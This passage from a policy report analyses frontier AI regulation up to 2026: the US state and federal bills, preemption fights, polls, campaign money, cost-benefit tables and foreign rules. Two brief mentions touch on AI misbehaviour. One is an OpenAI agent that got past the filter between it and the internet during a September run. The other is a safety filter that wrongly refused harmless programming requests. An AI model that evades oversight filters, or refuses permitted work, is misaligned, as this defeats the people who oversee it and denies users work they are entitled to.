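The two countries' rules also cover different activities. China's 2023 rules apply to services for the public and largely regulate the content those services produce. They exempt models that a company or laboratory uses only for research. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models inside the laboratory, including their internal use, but would leave most of their output unregulated. A Chinese developer could therefore train and use a powerful model internally with fewer formal duties than an American one, but would face more control over a chatbot it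 wanted to launch.

American standards would bind some Chinese companies too. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce. A Chinese company that sold access to a frontier model in the United States would presumably have the same duties as OpenAI. The standards would be much harder to enforce against a company that had no American office and posted its model online.

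Access to chips probably matters more to AI competition between the United States and China than the cost of complying with safety standards. According to Epoch AI, China is known to hold about 6% of the world's frontier AI chips, and it may also hold some of the chips whose owners are unknown. An American company that spends 0.6% of its budget on compliance still has access to far more computing power than its Chinese rivals. US decisions about how many chips Nvidia may sell to China could change that gap by much more than 0.6%.

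The worry about China is stronger for rules whose delays add up. Requiring a month's review before each new training run, as in the earlier example, would slow American progress by a seventh every year, and no fixed lead could last long at that rate. A standard that companies can meet while they keep training causes a single delay of at most a few weeks.

### Whether the slowed work is useful

Most uses of frontier models are harmless, and many are valuable. Bommasani and colleagues list possible advances in medicine, clean technology, education and agriculture. They also warn that, without proper safeguards, AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harms, and note that experts disagree about how likely these are.

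The table shows how much harm a standard would have to prevent to pay for itself. It assumes that one model has compliance costs of $20 million a year and is released 30 days late. As before, a pandemic that kills 1 million people counts as a loss of $13 trillion.

| | New model adds $200 million a year | New model adds $2 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | $16 million | $164 million |
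| Delay plus compliance | $36 million | $184 million |
| Fall in the chance of the pandemic that would repay it | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 71,000 |
| Fall in the chance of a $1 billion disaster that would repay it | 3.6 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

If an AI-enabled pandemic is a real possibility, a standard needs to reduce that risk only slightly to be worthwhile, but if the worst AI can do is a billion-dollar cyberattack, the standard has to prevent many of them. People who disagree about regulation often disagree about how severe the harm could be, not about the cost of audits.

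Opponents can assume larger benefits, such as the next model speeding up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year. A 30-day delay would then mean about 8,200 more deaths, a loss of $107 billion at $13 million per life. To offset this loss, the standard would have to cut the chance of the pandemic by about 1 in 120. Few people think one model is dangerous enough, and one standard effective enough, for a reduction that large.

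This is a serious argument against long waits, but it applies only if the model's release date is what delays medical progress. A new drug still needs years of trials, and researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. A standard could also delay only the models that fail a test, instead of delaying every model by 30 days, and most medical uses would then not be delayed. A regulator could also let hospitals and laboratories use a model before the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and its cybersecurity partners.

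Safety measures can make a model less useful without delaying its release. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, for example, also blocked harmless programming requests more often. A programmer who gets refusals every day loses more than one who waited three weeks for the model. Regulators who track only release dates would miss this, so they should also test how often a model refuses safe requests.

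### Whether standards could speed adoption

Supporters of mandatory standards sometimes argue that standards would speed up useful AI development. They say people will use AI sooner if they trust it, and companies will have to stop less often if they have fewer accidents.

Bommasani and colleagues cite some evidence of distrust from a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 31% were worried about generative AI and 17% pessimistic, compared with 27% who were optimistic and 11% who were excited. They suggest that well-designed policy could reassure the worried. But the survey did not include a question about whether an audit would change anyone's mind, and people often use technology that worries them. No study appears to have compared the adoption of a frontier model before and after its developer came under a mandatory standard, so the claim about trust is as speculative as the opponents'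 claim about lost growth.

The claim about accidents has better support, because the June suspension and OpenAI's pauses in August and September all followed a safeguard failure or a report of one. A 30-day test that prevented the September pause would have saved time overall if the pause lasted more than 30 days.

It is much less certain that a standard would have prevented it. OpenAI already had a filter between its agents and the internet, and the agent in the September run got past it. A design standard written at the start of 2026 might well have required that filter.

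## Political feasibility

A mandatory standard can be affordable and still never bind anyone. Its political feasibility depends on three hurdles:

- Enactment: a legislature must pass the rule and, in most countries, an executive must approve it.
- Survival: the rule must outlast attempts to repeal it, postpone it or override it with another law.
- Enforcement: an agency must be willing and able to act when a developer breaks the rule.

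A rule can be easy to adopt and still not last. The reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order needed no vote in Congress, so he could issue them quickly, and President Trump could revoke them just as quickly.

### What the state laws have in common

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at mandatory standards for frontier AI. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, to hire an outside auditor every year, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

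Newsom's criticism of compute thresholds is fair, but it is unlikely to have decided his veto of SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duty to hold back a dangerous model. Most of the remaining requirements concerned disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

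New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the fines by 90%, and brought the text close to California's. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, but its yearly audits do not begin until 2028.

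All three laws apply to a handful of companies and let a developer release a model without the state's permission. The fines are also small. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

Party control may explain as much as content does, since Democrats held the governor's office and the legislature in all three states. Utah's HB 286 had much the same content as SB 53, but its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican state. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House then objected and it died in the state Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters evidently did not punish him for the bill, though many things can decide a local primary.

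### Attempts to override state laws

The main threat to these state laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Supporters tried again with the fiscal 2026 defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

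Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The broadband programme is worth $42.5 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but the threat covers only the part that does not pay for building networks.

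Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot do so by itself. A federal statute, or a valid regulation under one, must conflict with the state law. The Federal Trade Commission has looked for such a conflict, and on 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

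Colorado's experience suggests that lawsuits can help push a state to weaken its AI law even if the legal theory behind them is weak. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 act, which regulated AI in decisions such as hiring. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a version based on notices to consumers, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The suits were probably not the only cause, since local businesses had complained about the act for two years.

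In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the framework covered child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. By that account, it did not address catastrophic risk, so it asked states to give up safety laws and offered little in their place.

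### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and that it leaves room for later regulation. Trump has called for "self-policing".

The accord did not need to be enacted because it is not legally binding. A signatory that breaks its promise to the president may face serious consequences while he is in office, but very few afterwards. The accord is still somewhat useful to people who want a statute, because a company that has agreed to outside auditors will find it awkward to tell Congress that outside audits are unworkable, although it can still object to an auditor with legal powers.

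### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill still pending will expire and need a sponsor to reintroduce it.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats and the independents who caucus with them vote together.

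| Step | Votes needed | Seats on the Democratic side | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators looks possible. Josh Hawley already sponsors a bill for mandatory testing. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that John Thune, the Republican leader, and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. But a bipartisan Senate bill has been expected for some time. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce one the following week.

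Overriding a veto would require a quarter of Republican senators and about 18% of House Republicans to vote against their own president. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten vetoes in his first term, on the annual defence bill, which members of both parties regard as essential.

For most purposes, a bill needs Trump's signature. He has dismissed calls to slow AI down as the work of "negative forces", according to CNA, so a cap or a pause has almost no chance before his term ends in January 2029. Standards are less certain to fail, because a developer can meet them without slowing much. Trump might sign a standards bill that gave him something he wants, such as preemption, which his administration has sought for a year and a half. He might also accept standards as part of a defence bill, or after an accident that made doing nothing look worse.

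Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill does not guarantee success. Supporters of preemption tried it with the 2025 budget and the fiscal 2026 defence bill, and failed both times because too many people objected to the measure itself.

### How the FRONTIER Act's preemption changed

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to Saxena, the sponsors split up the draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the FRONTIER Act itself on 23 July, though some later summaries date it to June. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

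The federal duties attracted much less opposition than the sponsors' treatment of state laws, which has now had three versions.

| Version | State laws it would override |
|---|---|
| June draft | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years |
| July bill, section 9(b) | New duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
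| Trahan's November outline | Only laws that protect people less than the federal one does |

The June draft would have overridden a California law on training data as well as the frontier laws. It pleased trade groups such as the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, but Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the override. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court to attack laws it was not meant to cover.

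The July bill kept a smaller override, and the two other Democrats behind the June draft stayed on as sponsors. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Rep. Scott Peters welcomes uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Rep. Suhas Subramanyam calls the bill imperfect but wants something that can pass this Congress and be signed into law.

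After the election Trahan moved to "floor" preemption, in which the federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. This suits a Democratic House, but it takes away much of what companies and Republicans were getting from the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Doing so could help the bill pass the House but make the president less likely to sign it.

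Courts would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which is often unclear. A state might give developers 15 days to report an incident but include near misses, while the federal law allows 72 hours and excludes them. The state law would then cover more incidents but allow slower reporting. Congress could avoid years of litigation by having an official compare the laws clause by clause and publish a list, or by letting the state keep its near-miss requirement and applying the federal deadline to all other incidents.

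A compromise may be possible between the July and November versions. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that opposed the June override, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On that principle, Congress could override state audit rules only once federal audits had started, and return the power to the states if the federal audits lapsed. Companies would get one set of audits, and no state would lose a working rule before federal audits replaced it. States would still object to losing the right to set stricter rules.

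### Rival bills and rival committees

A second bipartisan group, made up of Democratic Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Rep. Celeste Maloy, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy says the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards, which is notable after the White House's intervention there. Senator Mark Warner has also used the name SAFE AI Act for a different proposal, in which a federal standards agency would lead model testing.

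The outline is evidence that a Republican can support a federal minimum, but one member is far short of 31, and the sponsors have not yet published legal text. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, may supply more supporters.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. A select committee, set up for a single subject, could handle all of AI instead of splitting it among eight committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both houses, but he lost the leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

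When Schumer led the Senate's work on AI in 2023, he held nine closed-door forums that gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and data privacy then stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy, while Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Either explanation could be right, but the episode shows that a leader's interest in AI is not enough to pass a law.

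A select committee would save time only if it could itself send a bill to the floor. If it could only hold hearings, the same eight committees would still have to approve the text, and the select committee would mostly add delay.

### Developers, trade groups and unions

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the most public troubles this year, are also the most open to a federal law. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic has drafted a bill that, Baker Botts notes, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority unless there was "a strong federal law", so critics can reasonably ask whether its draft is strong enough to justify the override.

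The other developers have committed to less. Google, Meta and xAI signed the September accord, but signing it falls well short of endorsing a statute. Google DeepMind's chief executive and Musk agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that no industry-wide slowdown was needed, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI's suit in Colorado shows that a company can favour restraint in general but still fight a particular law.

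Supporting regulation can also serve a company's interests. A uniform federal law would replace several state ones, and a leading company with a large compliance staff may find it easier to meet than a newcomer would. These interests are a reason to read company drafts closely, but the companies' support still matters because a bill that every large developer opposed would have trouble winning over four Republican senators.

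The trade group CCIA wants a single national rulebook and has fought state bills one at a time. It asked Connecticut's governor in May to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July. Businesses are divided, however. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for compulsory incident reports, a government power to halt catastrophically risky models, and liability rules.

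Safety groups and unions mostly want binding rules and oppose overriding state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June override a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads in Trahan's home state urging her to drop it. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, said she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but rejected any attempt to limit what states can do, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

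There is more agreement on the duties themselves. Rep. Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

### Campaign money

Opponents of strict regulation have more money than its supporters. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees funded partly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safeguards. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. These are early figures for money raised or planned, so final spending on the 2026 elections may be quite different.

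Industry spending did not prevent a result that favours regulation. Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. But the Democrats' 259 seats could have many causes, and the total does not show how much AI contributed. Spending may matter more now, because a few committee leaders will decide which bills move. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* describes a letter sent two days after the election. In it, more than 50 groups asked the party's leaders to pass over anyone who takes money from industry-backed political committees or supports overriding stronger state laws.

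### What the polls measure

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". This result shows unease about speed but doesn't measure support for any particular remedy. Someone who chose that answer might want audits, a licence, a halt to all training, or no government action at all.

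A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center earlier in the year found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The majority among Republicans matters most for a bill that needs Republican votes, but the survey question did not name any particular rule.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed about 3,100 adults in spring 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). Given a choice, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred the fastest development with fewer rules. This is the best evidence here that people still support standards when told they might slow development, though the question also covered data security, which few people oppose.

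Support for a ban is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It reported that 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe and controllable, or never developed. That figure combines people who would accept a strict licence with people who want a permanent ban. The two groups would vote differently on the Sanders bill once its temporary pause ended.

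Crowell & Moring report that 56% of voters in the November exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Those measures are stronger evidence than poll answers because they have legal effect. But people can oppose a data centre over electricity bills or noise without having any view on frontier models.

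Together, the polls show broad support for safety rules in both parties, but support for a pause is uncertain. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to build support for a halt to all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and costing at least $1 million. Several incoming or sitting members of Congress already favour a ban or a pause, including Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed and Representative-elect William Lawrence, both from Michigan.

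### Enforcement under a reluctant president

A federal standard would depend on presidential appointees, such as the Under Secretary of Commerce in the FRONTIER Act. A president who disliked the law could weaken it without repealing it, by leaving the post empty, letting deadlines pass or appointing someone who asked for very little.

The FTC's current investigation is an early test. *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the agency was moving forward, but that there were doubts about how deep it would go, given the administration's light approach to regulation. Trump's officials can also act harshly, as Anthropic found in June. Developers may therefore have more reason to worry about losing the administration's favour than about breaking a rule.

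Congress could depend less on the executive by writing minimum requirements into the statute, which would apply even if officials never issued their own. It could also let states enforce the federal standard. Trahan's office said state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the June draft's frontier standards. Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, so some attorneys general would probably be willing to enforce a federal standard.

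Democratic-led committees will have subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks dozens of promised inquiries, and Lau and colleagues report that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents will be among the subjects. Committees can subpoena information that no law requires a company to report, but they have to know what to ask for, and they cannot order a developer to fix anything.

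States may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. If several states pass frontier AI laws in 2027, companies will have a stronger reason to accept a demanding federal law in exchange for uniform rules. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that state laws and greater public interest had already made her more optimistic about a deal.

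### Europe and Britain

The EU enacted its AI Act in 2024 but has recently had trouble keeping the law's requirements in place. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of those duties had been due on 2 August 2026.

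The delay did not cover duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began on schedule on 2 August. One likely reason is that the model duties had already applied for a year. Companies had written frameworks and signed the code of practice, so postponement would have saved them less. If that is right, Illinois's audits are more politically vulnerable than California's reporting rules, because opponents have until 2028 to stop the audits before anyone has paid for one.

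Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and then won a large majority. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Since Labour has had the votes to pass a bill, the obstacle must be the government's priorities rather than divided government. Those priorities probably include attracting investment and avoiding a quarrel with Washington.

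### South Korea, China and the US-China dialogue

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed easily, but its penalties are weak. In December 2024, 260 of the 264 members voting in the National Assembly supported it, less than two weeks after the assembly had impeached the president. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A fine that small would barely affect a developer that spends $760 million on a training run, though the developer might care about its reputation with Korean customers.

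Chinese agencies can issue binding rules without a contested vote, and large companies respond to them quickly. It is less clear whether the government wants to restrict what developers do inside their laboratories. Its 2023 rules exempt research, and foreign governments can't easily check whether officials have privately given companies stricter instructions.

After a summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, and no limit on training appears to have come of it. An incident channel needs no legislation, so either government can start or stop using it right away. A treaty with a compute cap would need a president willing to negotiate it and the votes of two-thirds of the senators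 present, or about 11 Republicans if all the Democrats agreed.

### Judging each instrument

The table gives a judgement of political feasibility in the United States up to January 2029, when Trump's term ends. It assumes no disaster large enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, because one could change the votes within weeks.

A federal statute survives more easily than a state law because repealing it takes the same 60 Senate votes as passing it. If it includes an expiry date, however, it can lapse without being repealed. The June draft's transparency and audit requirements would have lapsed after three years.

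| Instrument | Enactment | Survival | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Likely in more states; a fair chance in Congress | Good for a federal law; state laws remain open to preemption | Missing reports are easy to spot, but federal officials may not pursue them |
| Mandatory standard | A fair chance if developers write their own frameworks; lower if an agency sets the content | An official could weaken the requirements without repealing the law | Weak under an unwilling Under Secretary, unless states can enforce it |
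| Audit | A fair chance, since Illinois has passed one and the large developers accept outside audits in principle | Illinois's audit is vulnerable until 2028 | Limited at first by the number of qualified auditors |
| Licence | Unlikely, despite Hawley's support for compulsory testing | Open to budget cuts and pressure for quick approvals | Strong on paper, because a developer must come to the agency |
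| Emergency order | A fair chance, because rival bills and Anthropic's draft all include one | Good, since it costs companies nothing in an ordinary year | Depends on the judgement of the Commerce Secretary or a court |
| Cap | Very unlikely, since it would slow the largest developers by design | Poor if China does not accept the same cap | Possible for large sites at home; unproven between countries |
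| Ban | Very unlikely while Trump can veto it | Poor, since pressure to lift it would grow as rivals advanced | Easy to check for a compute limit; hard for a definition of superintelligence |
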